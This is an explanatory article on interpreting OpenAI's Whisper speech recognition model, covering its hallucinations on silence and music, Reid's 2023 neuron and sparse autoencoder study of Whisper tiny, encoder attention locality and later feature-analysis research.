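# Interpreting OpenAI's Whisper: encoder features and the causes of hallucination

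## Whisper, its hallucinations and the 2023 study

Whisper is a speech recognition model that turns recorded speech into text. OpenAI released it as a free download in September 2022, and it covers 99 languages. It is still heavily used. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, put one version, large-v3, at roughly 4.6 million downloads a month, about eight times as many as its nearest open rival, although newer models are more accurate in the languages they cover.

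When a recording contains silence, music or a long pause, Whisper sometimes writes fluent sentences that nobody spoke, a well-known fault that researchers call hallucination. The usual explanation is that the decoder, the half of Whisper that writes the text, works like a language model, predicting likely next words even when the audio contains none. *Interpreting OpenAI's Whisper* (EllenaR, 2023), by Ellena Reid, was one of the first attempts to study the model's internals. Later researchers cite it for the claim that the decoder is a weak language model.

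### How Whisper works

Whisper processes 30 seconds of audio at a time, padding shorter clips. It starts from a spectrogram, which shows how much energy the sound has at each frequency over time. In *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, the 2022 paper that introduced the model, Radford, Kim and colleagues used 80 frequency bands and one reading every 10 milliseconds, for a total of 3,000 readings. Two small convolution layers, which combine neighbouring readings, halve that number to produce a sequence of 1,500 vectors (lists of numbers), one for each 20 milliseconds.

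The encoder then passes this row through a stack of transformer blocks. In each block, self-attention combines information from different positions in the row, so the vector for one instant can include information about sound before and after it. A feed-forward network, the MLP, then processes each position separately. The encoder outputs another 1,500 vectors, not words.

The decoder writes the transcript one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Each of its blocks applies self-attention to the text so far, then cross-attention to the encoder's output, then an MLP. Information about the audio reaches the text only through cross-attention. At each step, the decoder assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one and adds it to the text. Each word therefore depends on both the audio and the words before it.

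Whisper has no separate speech detector. Instead, one special token means that the segment contains no speech, and the probability the decoder gives it is the no-speech probability. Radford and colleagues found that this probability alone did not reliably identify silent segments, so they added a second test. The software discards a segment only if the no-speech probability is above 0.6 and the average log-probability of the transcribed text is low (below −1). It therefore keeps a hallucination made of high-probability words, even when the no-speech probability is high.

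OpenAI trained the encoder and decoder together on 680,000 hours of audio with matching transcripts from the internet. The labels are called "weak" because they are whatever text came with the audio, cleaned up by automatic filters and some manual inspection. The training data also included segments without speech, at a reduced rate. The decoder had no separate training on text, so it learned about language only from transcripts paired with audio. Early versions wrote names for the speakers, almost always wrong ones, because many transcripts included names that could not be inferred from the audio. These wrong names were effectively hallucinations, clearly caused by the training text. OpenAI eliminated them with a short round of extra training on transcripts without names.

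The original models range from tiny, with 39 million parameters and four blocks each in the encoder and decoder, to large, with 1.55 billion parameters and 32 blocks in each. Most recent studies test large-v3. According to its model card, OpenAI's *Whisper*, OpenAI trained that version on 1 million hours of weakly labelled audio and 4 million hours of audio transcribed by an earlier version, large-v2.

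### Terms for looking inside a model

The vocabulary comes from research on text models. The residual stream is the running vector at each position. Every attention layer and MLP adds its output to this vector, and the next layer takes the sum as its input. A neuron is one unit in the hidden layer of an MLP. One way to study a neuron is to collect the inputs that activate it most strongly and see what they share. Often they share something clear, such as a phoneme, a unit of speech sound that distinguishes words. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026) give the common explanation in *AudioSAE* that a model represents more things than a layer has dimensions, so it stores them as overlapping directions instead of giving each its own neuron.

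A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to undo the overlap. It is a separate network that takes an activation vector $x$ and computes

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}f(x) + b_{dec}.$$

$f(x)$ is usually much longer than $x$, but only a few of its entries are active at once. Training makes the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ as close to $x$ as possible. Each entry of $f(x)$ is a feature, and its column in $W_{dec}$ is the feature's direction in activation space.

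A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations, for example to tell speech from noise. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers change the activations and check how the output changes. Patching replaces an activation from one input with an activation recorded on another. In *Beyond Transcription*, Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues patched activations from white noise into runs on speech. Ablation sets an activation to zero. Steering shifts activations along a chosen direction while the model runs, for example to make it output no text for a silent clip.

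### What Whisper writes when nobody speaks

In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) ran 13,140 short interview segments through OpenAI's transcription service. Some of the speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that usually follows a brain injury. One clip contained only the words "pick the bread and peanut butter". Whisper transcribed this as an instruction to add butter, then added text about a mixing bowl and softened butter. A month later, it produced a different recipe from the same clip, with sticks to dip in egg wash. Another clip ended with Cinderella dancing with the prince, and Whisper added "Thank you for watching!" It also added a "blood-soaked stroller" to a sentence about rescuing a father and a cat.

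In spring 2023 about 1.4% of the segments produced a hallucination, and 38% of the hallucinated transcripts contained something harmful, such as invented violence or a made-up name or illness. The rate was 1.7% for speakers with aphasia and 1.2% for the others. These are probably undercounts, since the method compared two runs and could miss hallucinations that were the same in both. By December 2023 only 12 of the 187 segments that had reliably failed still did so, probably because OpenAI had updated the software to skip silent stretches. But Fortune (2024) reported that medical centres were rushing to use Whisper-based tools for doctors' consultations despite OpenAI's warnings about high-risk uses, and that a University of Michigan researcher had found hallucinations in eight of every ten public-meeting transcripts he inspected. That figure is compatible with the 1.4% rate because Whisper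 has far more chances to fail in a whole meeting than in a ten-second clip.

In most of those examples, the invented text follows real speech. Later research focuses on two more clear-cut cases: text produced for audio without speech, and text that repeats over and over.

The correct transcript of non-speech audio is empty, so any text Whisper produces from it is an error. In 2025, Barański and colleagues gave large-v3 recordings without speech, with the language set to English and the model choosing the most likely token at each step. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, 2026) reports that, in their test, the model produced text for 40.3% of the recordings. Much of it consisted of repeated acknowledgments, phrases that typically end subtitle files, fillers, applause labels and spelled-out animal noises. The rate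 also varied with clip length. The common phrases recurred regularly enough for Barański's team to compile a list of them and use it to filter finished transcripts.

The subtitle phrases very probably come from subtitles in Whisper's training data. *The Sound of Silence* (Healy, 2025) gives examples from other languages. A German user got "Untertitelung des ZDF für funk, 2017", a credit to the broadcaster ZDF, and a Romanian user got reminders to like and subscribe. Healy quotes a commenter's explanation that the training data included YouTube audio with its subtitles, and that subtitlers often put their credit at the end, after the talking has stopped. Radford and colleagues describe the data as transcripts from the internet, so YouTube is an inference, though a strong one given the phrases.

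This account differs slightly from the language-model one. If silence has become a cue for a subtitle credit, the decoder is responding to the encoder's output for silence rather than relying on text alone.

Whisper's hallucination rate on non-speech audio depends on the audio, the settings and what counts as output. The figures below are all for large-v3.

| Study | Audio | What counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
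| Barański and colleagues | Non-speech recordings | Any text | 40.3% |
| Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala | ESC-50, environmental sounds | Text left after the no-speech filter | 44.25% |
| Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala | UrbanSound8K, city sounds | Text left after the no-speech filter | 76.08% |
| Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala | FSD50K, without speech, voices or music | Text left after the no-speech filter | 21.35% |
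| Zolkepli | FSD50K, voice-free clips | Words | 89.9% |
| Zolkepli | Room tone, 42 clips | Words | 61.9% |
| Zolkepli | Music, 600 clips | Words | 97.0% |

Two of the rows use clips from the same sound collection, FSD50K, but their rates differ by a factor of four. The studies selected different clips, but filtering is the more likely reason for the gap. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala discarded text when the no-speech probability was high enough, while Zolkepli used plain greedy decoding, partly because common production software omits Whisper's own safeguards. If a lone full stop counts as output, Zolkepli's rate is 100% for all three kinds of audio. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reports 86.88% for large-v3 and 72.63% for Whisper small. The larger model also did worse on ESC-50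 and UrbanSound8K.

All of this is consistent with the 1.4% from the interviews, where nearly every clip contained speech. Zolkepli searched existing collections for long token runs and for words where a speech detector found no speech. These appeared in 54.7% of clips from AudioSet, which is uncut YouTube audio, and in 0.41% of clips from GigaSpeech, which also uses YouTube audio but cuts it into segments that fit the speech.

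To test repetition, Zolkepli made 1,440 clips in which a sound unit recurs a known number of times and compared the count in the transcript with the true one. At the 95th percentile, large-v3 wrote the correct number, while turbo, a version with four decoder layers instead of 32, wrote 18.3 times the true number. On 42 clips of room tone, the two models wrote words on 25 and 26 clips. One pair of models is weak evidence, but a large difference in repetition with almost no difference on silence fits poorly with Zolkepli's view that both failures have the same source.

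### Reid's study

Reid did the work in the summer 2023 cohort of SERI MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety research with mentors. Lee Sharkey supervised the project. *AudioSAE* credits his 2023 work with introducing the idea of using sparse autoencoders to analyse language models. Reid published a blog post with playable audio samples, *Interpreting OpenAI's Whisper*, on 5 September 2023, and a post of the same name on the forum LessWrong on 24 September. Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, asked questions in the comments.

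Reid's motive was safety. Interpretability research had mostly dealt with text and image models, but new models were starting to combine text with images and seemed likely to add sound and video. Reid argued that if researchers cannot understand the representations that feed the more "cognitive" parts of such a model, they are unlikely to understand those parts, where any dangerous computation would probably occur. Reid studied Whisper tiny, which has 39 million parameters and four encoder layers.

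The post makes three claims:

1. The encoder learns features that people can recognise. Reid listened to the clips that most strongly activated a given neuron or sparse autoencoder feature and often heard one particular phoneme.
2. Encoder attention is highly localised, meaning that positions read mostly from audio close to them in time.
3. The decoder alone acts as a weak language model.

In the main test of the claim about the decoder, Reid gave the encoder only padding, put a first word into the transcript by hand, and looked at the 20 tokens the decoder ranked most likely to come next. The rankings followed common word pairs. Reid also found that the decoder's internal vectors are close together for words with similar meanings or sounds ("rug" is near "mug" and "tug"), and that some neurons in its first layer respond to food, ordinal numbers or verbs for moving things. Reid describes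 the decoder's language ability as rudimentary and says it was to be expected.

Padding with no speech is close to the situation in which Whisper hallucinates, but in this test the experimenter supplied the first word. The test therefore doesn't show why the decoder starts producing text at all instead of favouring the no-speech token or ending the transcript, which a theory of hallucination has to explain.

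Reid was not trying to explain hallucination, and mentioned it only in replies to a reader's questions about the post. Reid said that Whisper either hallucinates or transcribes one speaker when several people talk at once, and that it outputs nothing or makes up unrelated text when given music or nature sounds.

### Where the language-model explanation comes from

Radford and colleagues at OpenAI, who proposed Whisper, called its decoder "an audio-conditional language model" and listed repeat loops and "complete hallucination" among the errors that remained. They attributed such errors to a mixture of failures in sequence-to-sequence modelling, language modelling and matching text to audio. They also wrote that it was unclear how much of Whisper's benefit came from training the encoder, the decoder or both, and suggested training a model without a decoder as one way to find out.

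OpenAI was more direct in the model card, where it hypothesised that the models hallucinate because, given their general knowledge of language, they mix predicting the next word with transcribing the audio. The same sentence appears in an older version, OpenAI's *Model Card*, whose list of releases stops at December 2022, so the idea very probably predates Reid's post.

Koenecke and colleagues took up the idea in 2024, alongside a second hypothesis that long pauses trigger hallucinations. They ran the 187 segments on which Whisper had hallucinated through six speech recognition products from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI, and found no comparable hallucinations. The comparison favored the other products, because the segments were chosen for Whisper's failures. A product that hallucinated as often as Whisper, but on unrelated clips, would do so on only about three of the 187.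 Finding no hallucinations from one product is therefore weak evidence that it hallucinates less than Whisper, but finding none from all six is stronger evidence. They also suggested that the language model inside Whisper might resemble ChatGPT, which is hard to reconcile with the decoder's lack of text pretraining.

By 2026 researchers were stating the claim more firmly. Glazer and colleagues write that it is "well established" that Whisper's decoder functions as a weak language model, and cite two works for this, one of which is Reid's post. Reid had tested the smallest Whisper and called the work "by no means comprehensive", while Glazer's team was studying large-v3, which is about 40 times the size. They did test the assumption that the encoder deals only with sound. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala state the explanation cautiously, saying that the decoder can still give fluent text a high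 probability when the evidence for speech is weak. Zolkepli states it as fact, writing that when the acoustic evidence runs out "the prior takes over".

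## What activates individual neurons and sparse autoencoder features

### Naming neurons by ear

To find out what a neuron in Whisper tiny responds to, Reid ran 10,000 two-second clips through the encoder, about five and a half hours of audio, and picked out the clips that activated the neuron most strongly. Reid then amplified the audio around the peak, listened, and named the sound. For neuron 0 of encoder block 2, it was "m". (Blocks count from 0, so block 2 is the third of four.)

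Each encoder block in Whisper tiny has 1,536 neurons. Reid published labels for the first 50 in block 2:

| What Reid heard | Neurons | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Speech sounds | 37 | "m", "w", "th", "eer" |
| Noise | 2 | |
| A microphone turning on | 1 | |
| Nothing nameable ("N/A") | 10 | |

The 37 speech labels don't correspond exactly to phonemes. One is "vowels", "b/d" covers two consonants, and "the" is a whole word. Some labels recur, such as "w", which three neurons share. Neuron 16 is labelled "I" on Reid's blog and "l" in the LessWrong version, probably because of a typo.

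In a reply to Neel Nanda, Reid said that layers 0 and 1 had no "listenable" features and guessed that their neurons respond to frequency patterns instead of sounds a person would recognise.

Labelling by ear can mistake a response to frequency for a response to a phoneme. Speech sounds differ in frequency, so even a single high-frequency band of the raw spectrogram would be strongest on clips of "s", and a listener might well call it an "s" neuron. Reid could have measured how often this happens by labelling neurons from an untrained network, or by giving a second listener the clips without saying which neuron they came from. Without such a baseline, nobody can say how far 37 out of 50 exceeds chance. *Property Neurons in Self-Supervised Speech Transformers* (2024), a study of other speech models, more strictly computed how often each neuron was active together with each speech sound and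 dropped the pairs that fell below a baseline. Reid's blanks in layers 0 and 1 are still some reassurance, because a listener inclined to hear phonemes everywhere would probably have heard them there too.

Reid cautioned that the strongest example for a neuron comes from a limited collection of clips, so a neuron that looks like a "w" neuron might respond even more to a sound the collection lacks. Reid suggested adapting DeepDream, a method from image research that constructs an input to maximise a neuron's activation.

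In late 2024, Sadov's *Feature Discovery in Audio Models* partially checked Reid's findings by repeating the search with different tools. Sadov's open-source program, *FREUD*, displays spectrograms of the clips that most activate a chosen neuron, with the activation drawn on top. Using LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings, Sadov found that the top clips for the first 50 neurons matched Reid's table, with one apparent exception. Sadov knew Reid's labels while looking, so this is weaker evidence than a blind test. The exception was neuron 38, Reid's microphone neuron, which seemed to Sadov to respond most to the start of an exclamation. Audiobooks probably contain few sounds of microphones being switched on, so this may be the dataset bias that Reid warned about.

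### Similar sounds in one neuron

The top clips also leave out anything that activates a neuron less strongly. If "sh" always activates a neuron at half the strength of "j", the top clips will all contain "j". The weaker response still affects the model, because the neuron's contribution to the residual stream is proportional to its activation.

Reid therefore also listened to clips from different ranges of activation. Two neurons that had each seemed to respond to a single phoneme turned out to respond to more than one, so Reid called them polysemantic. Neuron 1 responded to "sh", "ch" and "j", and neuron 3 responded to hard "c" and "g".

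But these sounds are closely related, and "polysemantic" usually describes a neuron that responds to unrelated things. "Ch" is roughly a "t" run into a "sh", "j" is "ch" with the vocal cords vibrating, and hard "c" and "g" also differ mainly in that vibration. Sadov made a similar objection about neuron 1, arguing that all its sounds are a bit like "j", so a high activation could mean that the sound is almost certainly "j" and a lower one that it might be. On that reading, the neuron represents only one sound. Reid's examples fit both readings, and they are much weaker evidence of polysemanticity than a neuron that responded to both "m" and a door slamming would be.

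Sadov also doubted that these neurons encode sounds in a simple way, because of their negative activations. The most negative activations of neuron 0 fell on "m", as its highest ones did, although in a simple encoding they should mean that there is no "m". The most negative activations of neuron 1 often came just before and after a strong positive peak. Sadov took this "bookending" as evidence that the encoding is nonlinear.

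The function that produces the activations offers a simpler explanation. Whisper's MLPs use

$$\mathrm{GELU}(z) = z\,\Phi(z),$$

where $z$ is the input to the neuron and $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. For large positive $z$ the output is close to $z$, and for very negative $z$ it is close to 0. In between, it dips to a minimum of about −0.17, at $z \approx -0.75$. The most negative output therefore comes from an input that falls slightly short of activating the neuron, and an input that climbs from far below zero to a peak and back passes through the dip twice. The bookending values that Sadov reports for neuron 1 lie between −0.17 and −0.15, right at the minimum. An ordinary "m" neuron would behave in the same way, with near misses that sound like "m".

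### Words and rhymes in the decoder

Reid applied the same method to the first MLP layer of the decoder, reading the transcripts of the top clips instead of listening for a phoneme. The food neuron's list includes "cheese", "for lunch", "this salad" and "I'm a steak". The list for the neuron for moving things includes "or throw", "was brushing" and "swept the". The number neuron's list is mostly ordinals, such as "the 8th" and "of 16th", but also includes "3,000" and "Amen Perth". "Perth" ends in "th" like those ordinals, so this neuron may respond partly to the ending.

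Reid concluded that the model already works at the level of words by the first decoder MLP, and that it has rudimentary language-modelling ability. The first conclusion is true but unsurprising, since the decoder's input consists of words and pieces of words. These neurons are not enough evidence for the second. A neuron can respond to both "cheese" and "salad" because their input vectors are similar, without helping to predict the next word.

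Those input vectors are the token embeddings. For chosen words, Reid plotted the 20 tokens with the most similar embeddings, measured by cosine similarity (how closely two vectors point in the same direction). The neighbours were often a mixture of rhymes, like "rug" and "mug", and words with related meanings.

A reader asked whether text-only language models also group words by sound. Reid didn't expect them to, because a text-only model has to predict which words can follow a given text, while Whisper also has to account for words that could be confused with similar-sounding ones. If the audio sounds like "rug", the speaker may have said "mug". Whisper's design makes this explanation plausible. Radford and colleagues describe a decoder that uses the same table of vectors to represent input tokens and to score candidates for the next one. When the audio leaves two words in doubt, both should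 score highly, which is easier if their vectors are similar. Reid's answer was a prediction, though, and the post has no comparison with a text-only model.

### From neurons to learned features

In an MLP, GELU acts on each neuron separately, which encourages individual neurons to represent single features. The residual stream lacks this pressure, because one could rotate all its vectors and adjust the layers that read and write them without changing Whisper's output. Sadov found that single coordinates of the residual stream did not correspond to recognisable sounds.

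Reid therefore trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream after blocks 2 and 3. Sadov, who followed the same design, describes a loss with two parts:

$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert f(x)\rVert_1.$$

The first part penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises the total size of the entries in $f(x)$, which pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two parts. Reid again listened to the top clips and published six examples. In block 3 the features matched "r", "n" and "p". In block 2 they matched "l" as in "lost", the vowel in "time", and the group "an/in/on". Reid called the features "highly interpretable" but gave no count like the one for neurons, so these six could be typical or the best of many.

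Sadov's autoencoder for block 2 had only 200 features, fewer than the 384 numbers in the vector it decomposed. The features tended to combine similar phonemes, as Sadov expected with so few. One feature activated at word boundaries, even where there was no silence. A larger autoencoder distinguished phonemes more clearly, but it also had many "dead" features, which never activate.

Sadov also changed some features to see how the transcript changed, which Reid had not done. Feature 30 seemed to represent "th", and when Sadov turned it down on one recording, "th" disappeared from several places in the transcript. In large-v3, feature 7744 was active between words where a reader would expect a comma, and multiplying it by 100 filled the transcript with commas. These are single demonstrations, and a factor of 100 is very large, but they show that the features can influence the output in the way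 their labels suggest. Listening to recordings alone can't show this. Sadov also found large-v3 features for silence before speech and for the start of speech after silence.

A later LessWrong post, *Analysis of Whisper Tiny Using Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for features in the last encoder layer that reflect the speaker's gender or accent. A classifier trained on the top few features to predict gender recognised almost none of the female voices. Results were better for accent, where some features differed visibly between groups in a sample of 25 clips for each of five accents. The author considered this sample too small to train a classifier.

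The gender result is weak evidence that the information is missing. A classifier can fail this way just because its training data contains many more men. The autoencoder was also hardly sparse. Only 48% of its entries were zero, so about 600 were active at a time, more than the 384 numbers in its input. The author admits taking on too much and relying heavily on AI models for the analysis and code.

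### AudioSAE

The most thorough study of this kind is *AudioSAE*, which Aparin and colleagues presented at a computational linguistics conference in March 2026. They trained sparse autoencoders on every encoder layer of Whisper small and of HuBERT, a speech model that learns by predicting masked stretches of audio and has no text decoder. Each autoencoder was trained on just under 2,800 hours of audio, about 45% music, 40% speech and 15% other sounds.

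Each dictionary has 6,144 features, eight times the width of the model's vectors. The loss is the reconstruction error alone, $\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2$. Sparsity comes from BatchTopK, which keeps the $50n$ largest feature activations in a batch of $n$ vectors and sets the rest to zero. Each 20-millisecond frame therefore has 50 active features on average, though a complicated frame can have more.

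If features reflect something real in the model, a second autoencoder trained from a different random start should find most of them again. Aparin and colleagues counted two features as the same if both were active on more than half of the frames where either was active. They summarize the overlap between autoencoders as more than 50%, but they report this comparison only for HuBERT, and the overlap varies widely by layer and type of audio.

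| HuBERT layer | Speech | Environmental sounds | Music |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 7% | 6% |
| 4 | 29% | 23% | 25% |
| 7 | 48% | 37% | 41% |
| 10 | 70% | 44% | 55% |
| 12 | 51% | 30% | 37% |

These percentages are shares of all 6,144 features, and features that were never active on the test audio count as unmatched, so the percentages may understate the agreement a little. Even so, the claim holds for speech only in layers 10 and 12. For Whisper, the closest comparison is between a finished autoencoder and an earlier stage of its training, which provides little evidence about random starts. The two models shared very few features. In the last layer, only 180 HuBERT features had a match in Whisper.

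### Whether the features are phoneme detectors

A detector for "m" should be active when there is an "m" and inactive otherwise. *AudioSAE* seems to show such detectors in the last encoder layer of Whisper small, with a phoneme accuracy of 0.92 (HuBERT scored 0.89). The researchers aligned 1,000 recordings with their transcripts to find which phoneme was spoken in each frame. They gave a feature a phoneme's label if that phoneme accounted for more than half of the frames on which the feature was active. Then, on 1,000 test recordings, they counted a frame as correct if at least one active feature had the right label.

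This test is lenient because a feature labelled "m" can spend nearly half its active frames on other sounds. With around 50 features active at once and only about 40 phonemes in English, each frame also has many chances to be counted as correct, and wrong labels aren't penalized. The 0.92 means that the active features nearly always include one with the right label, but not that anyone could tell which one it is.

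In a second test, Aparin and colleagues tried to erase a vowel. They used recordings of five people saying the letters of the alphabet, ranked the features by how well they separated "A" from the other letters, and removed them one at a time, retraining a classifier after each removal. "A" became almost unrecognisable after they had removed 1,152 features, about 19% of the dictionary. The other vowels remained recognisable until more than 27% were gone, so the features separate vowels to some extent. According to the paper's appendix, this experiment used HuBERT, so it applies to Whisper only by analogy.

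The number of features that must be removed also depends on the classifier. With standard regularisation, which keeps a classifier from relying too heavily on any one input, removing 160 to 400 was enough. The researchers prefer the higher figure from the unrestricted classifier because it is better at finding whatever information remains, but they concede that it was unstable, having more features than training examples. When they added features instead of removing them, only one or two were enough to recognise a vowel. One or two raw HuBERT coordinates were also enough, so this did not require the autoencoder.

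Many features carry information about a vowel, so that information is easy to find but hard to remove. The term "phoneme detector" is misleading if it suggests that the model depends on a single feature for each sound. Reid's labels are better read as descriptions of what a neuron or feature responds to most.

Some of the clearest features in *AudioSAE* are for sounds other than phonemes. The researchers searched for single features that picked out a labelled sound with an F1 score above 0.5, where F1 combines the share of real cases found with the share of detections that are right, and 1 is perfect. They found features for laughter in layers 1, 6 and 9 of Whisper small. The layer 1 feature suggests that early layers can contain recognisable features after all, at least in a larger model and when the search includes non-speech sounds. They found no reliable feature for breathing or animal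 sounds. Automatic labelling worked for alarms and birdsong but failed on speech. The software described a feature for the syllable "ba" as "a man is speaking", for example. Researchers still need human listeners or aligned transcripts to label phoneme features.

Recent work on text models suggests that even trained dictionaries should be compared with baselines. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary sparse autoencoders with versions that had some parts fixed at random values. The partly random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the fully trained ones. In an artificial setting with known true features, the autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features while explaining 71% of the variance. *AudioSAE* found that its best features do better than randomly chosen ones from the same dictionary, but that baseline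 is easier to beat than a partly random autoencoder.

Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues are more pessimistic about Whisper in particular in *Faithful Is Not Interpretable* (ICML 2026). They examined seven audio encoders using sparse autoencoders and transcoders, similar networks that predict the next layer's activations instead of rebuilding the current ones. The transcoders explained up to 99.8% of the variance in the next layer, but in Whisper small they found no routes between layers that were specific to a single class of audio. CLAP-HTSAT, a model trained to match sounds with descriptions, concentrated the evidence for a label in an average of about eight features, while the speech encoders spread it over larger and more polysemantic sets.

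Those results don't contradict Reid's "m" neuron, because they concern classes of audio, which are much broader than phonemes. The researchers' test with corrupted audio is more of a problem for labels like Reid's. When they degraded the sound, Whisper small's overall vectors kept roughly the same direction, but the sparse features that their classifier relied on stopped activating, and its score fell further than it did with any other encoder. A feature that reliably activates on a sound in clean recordings may therefore not activate on the same sound in a noisy one.

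## How far the encoder looks and what it encodes besides sound

Experiments on a large Whisper model suggest that its encoder represents something about meaning as well as sound. Reid's second claim, based on earlier work with a much smaller Whisper, was that encoder attention is highly localised. If the encoder used only the fraction of a second of audio needed to recognise a sound such as "m", any expectation about which words go together would have to come from the decoder, which would fit the usual explanation of hallucination.

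### The attention map

In each layer, self-attention gives every position a set of weights over all 1,500 positions. One layer's weights show only a single step, because the vectors it reads already contain information that earlier layers moved around. Reid therefore combined the layers, using a method from research on image-and-text models:

$$R_{t+1} = R_t + \bar{A}_{t+1}R_t, \qquad \bar{A}_t = \mathbb{E}[\nabla A_t \circ A_t].$$

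$A_t$ holds the attention weights of layer $t$. The method multiplies each weight by its gradient $\nabla A_t$, which measures how much the output would change with that weight, so weights that don't affect the output count for little. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the layer's heads, the separate sets of attention weights computed in parallel (Whisper tiny has six per layer). $R$ starts as the identity matrix, where each position relates only to itself. By the last layer, $R$ estimates how much each stretch of audio contributes to each output vector.

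During speech, nearly all the weight in Reid's map lies close to the diagonal, meaning that positions draw on audio near them in time. Part of this comes from the method, since the identity matrix puts weight on the diagonal before any attention takes place. Averaging over heads can also hide a single long-range head. Still, a model that relied heavily on distant audio would show more weight away from the diagonal.

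The pattern changes when the speech ends, at about position 500, or 10 seconds into the clip. All later positions attend back to the end of the speech, the last of them from almost 20 seconds away, so attention isn't local for about two-thirds of the positions in this example. This could matter for hallucination because the vectors for silence after speech may contain information about the speech, though Reid didn't test what they contain.

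### Narrowing the window

Reid then blocked attention to anything beyond the $k$ nearest positions on either side. Whisper's original transcript of the test clip, taken from the interview show *Hot Ones*, was "hot ones. The show where celebrities answer hot questions while feeding even hotter wings."

The error counts below cover wrong, missing and added words relative to those 14, but exclude the introductions that some transcripts add at the end.

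| $k$ | Each side | Reach over four layers | Errors | Transcript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 750 | 15 s | Whole window | 0 | Original |
| 100 | 2 s | 8 s | 3 | Ends "what feeding, eating hot wings", then adds "I am Shana Evans. I'm Join Today." |
| 75 | 1.5 s | 6 s | 8 | Loses "hot ones" and adds "Hi, I'm Shannon, and I'm joined today." |
| 50 | 1 s | 4 s | 10 | Ends "what leading, what leading, what are we" |
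| 20 | 0.4 s | 1.6 s | 14 | "I'm joined today" |
| 10 | 0.2 s | 0.8 s | 14 | Empty |

Reid writes that the restriction has "minimal effects" and calls the transcript at $k = 75$ reasonably accurate, but a transcript with eight errors in 14 words is poor. The added introductions may be real speech, though. The show's host is Sean Evans, so the unmasked model probably left out the end of the clip. If it did, its transcript is also incorrect.

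The test also restricts distance less than it seems to, because the limit applies to each layer separately. At $k = 75$, a position in the second layer receives information from neighbours that already contain information from up to 75 positions further away. Four layers can therefore pass information across $4k$ positions, or 6 seconds on each side. "Answer hot questions" comes about 3 seconds into the clip, so 6 seconds probably covers most or all of the sentence.

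On the other hand, the mask may do damage unrelated to lost context. Attention weights must add up to 1, so a head that normally attends to distant positions has to put its weight on nearby ones. The next layer then gets inputs unlike any in training. The mask also stops most of the silent positions from attending directly to the end of the speech. These effects can't be separated by testing one clip on a model that wasn't retrained with the mask.

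In the comments, Neel Nanda pointed out that some heads must attend further, given the damage at $k = 75$, and predicted that most heads, but not all, would be highly local, as in language models. Reid replied that the patterns for individual heads looked that way. About four of the six heads in each layer tolerate $k = 10$, while one or two carry information across time and account for the damage. Reid gave no figures for individual heads, but this split explains why masking all of them at $k = 10$ leaves no text. It also weakens the post's contrast with text models.

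Attention may spread out in the last layer. The LessWrong author who looked for gender and accent features in Whisper tiny also plotted the attention of the first head in each layer for one recording. Attention followed a sharp diagonal in the first layer, which broadened over the next two. In the fourth and last layer, attention went largely to the early part of the sequence. But the recording lasted 14.5 seconds, so just over half of the positions were padding, and the pattern may come from silent positions attending to earlier ones, as in Reid's map.

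### Cutting words out

In a third test, Reid ran the encoder on padding alone and overwrote part of its output for the *Hot Ones* clip with the resulting vectors. Overwriting positions 0 to 50, the first second, removed "hot ones" from the transcript. Overwriting positions 150 to 175, from 3 to 3.5 seconds, left "The show where celebrities while feeding even hotter wings." Reid describes the missing words as "hot questions", but "answer" is missing too. Those three words normally take more than half a second to say, so the decoder probably dropped some words that were only partly overwritten.

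The test shows that the decoder needs the vectors from around the time of a word to write that word, but not that those vectors contain only local information. The result would be the same if the vectors for "wings" also held a good deal of information about the start of the sentence.

The gap left the sentence ungrammatical, but the decoder didn't add a verb to repair it. In this example, at least, the audio affected the decoder's output more than fluency did.

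More recent work confirms that the decoder usually moves through the audio in order. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) averaged cross-attention over the heads of each decoder layer in *NPUsper*, a live transcription system for phones and laptops. In the last layer, attention for a content word peaks at the point in the audio where the word is spoken, and the peak moves forward from word to word. Punctuation has no clear peak. Individual heads vary more than the average suggests. *Whisper Has an Internal Word Aligner* (2025) includes some attention maps that look like word alignments and others that clearly don't.

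Lee and colleagues use this to catch hallucinations. For each new word, they find the position that gained the most attention since the previous word and the position that lost the most. If the gain is earlier in the audio than the loss, attention has jumped backwards and the system stops writing. On 250 audiobook clips without the usual padding, this cut the hallucination rate from 34.4% to zero for Whisper base and, with the same settings, from 36.4% to 6.8% for Whisper medium. Skipping punctuation reduced the share of unwanted alarms from 67.4% to 19.2%. All of these clips contain speech, and the method may work less well in silence, where there are no words for attention to follow.

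### Encoders that engineers retrained to look less far

Live captioning needs an encoder that can start before the speaker has finished. Whisper's original encoder is badly suited to this because removing later audio changes the vectors for earlier audio, as Krichli, Raj and Keshet (2025) show in *CarelessWhisper*. Engineers have therefore retrained the encoder with restricted attention, which avoids the unfamiliar inputs in Reid's test.

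In *WhisperKit*, Durmus, Okan and colleagues (2025) did this with the 32-layer encoder of large-v3-turbo. They divided the 30-second window into blocks and measured word error rates on clean audiobooks and company earnings calls.

| What each position can attend to | Audiobooks | Earnings calls |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (original) | 1.93% | 11.55% |
| Its own 15-second block | 2.25% | 12.85% |
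| Its own 10-second block | 3.39% | 13.86% |
| Its own 5-second block | 25.58% | 39.75% |
| Its own 5-second block and all earlier ones | 2.32% | 12.89% |

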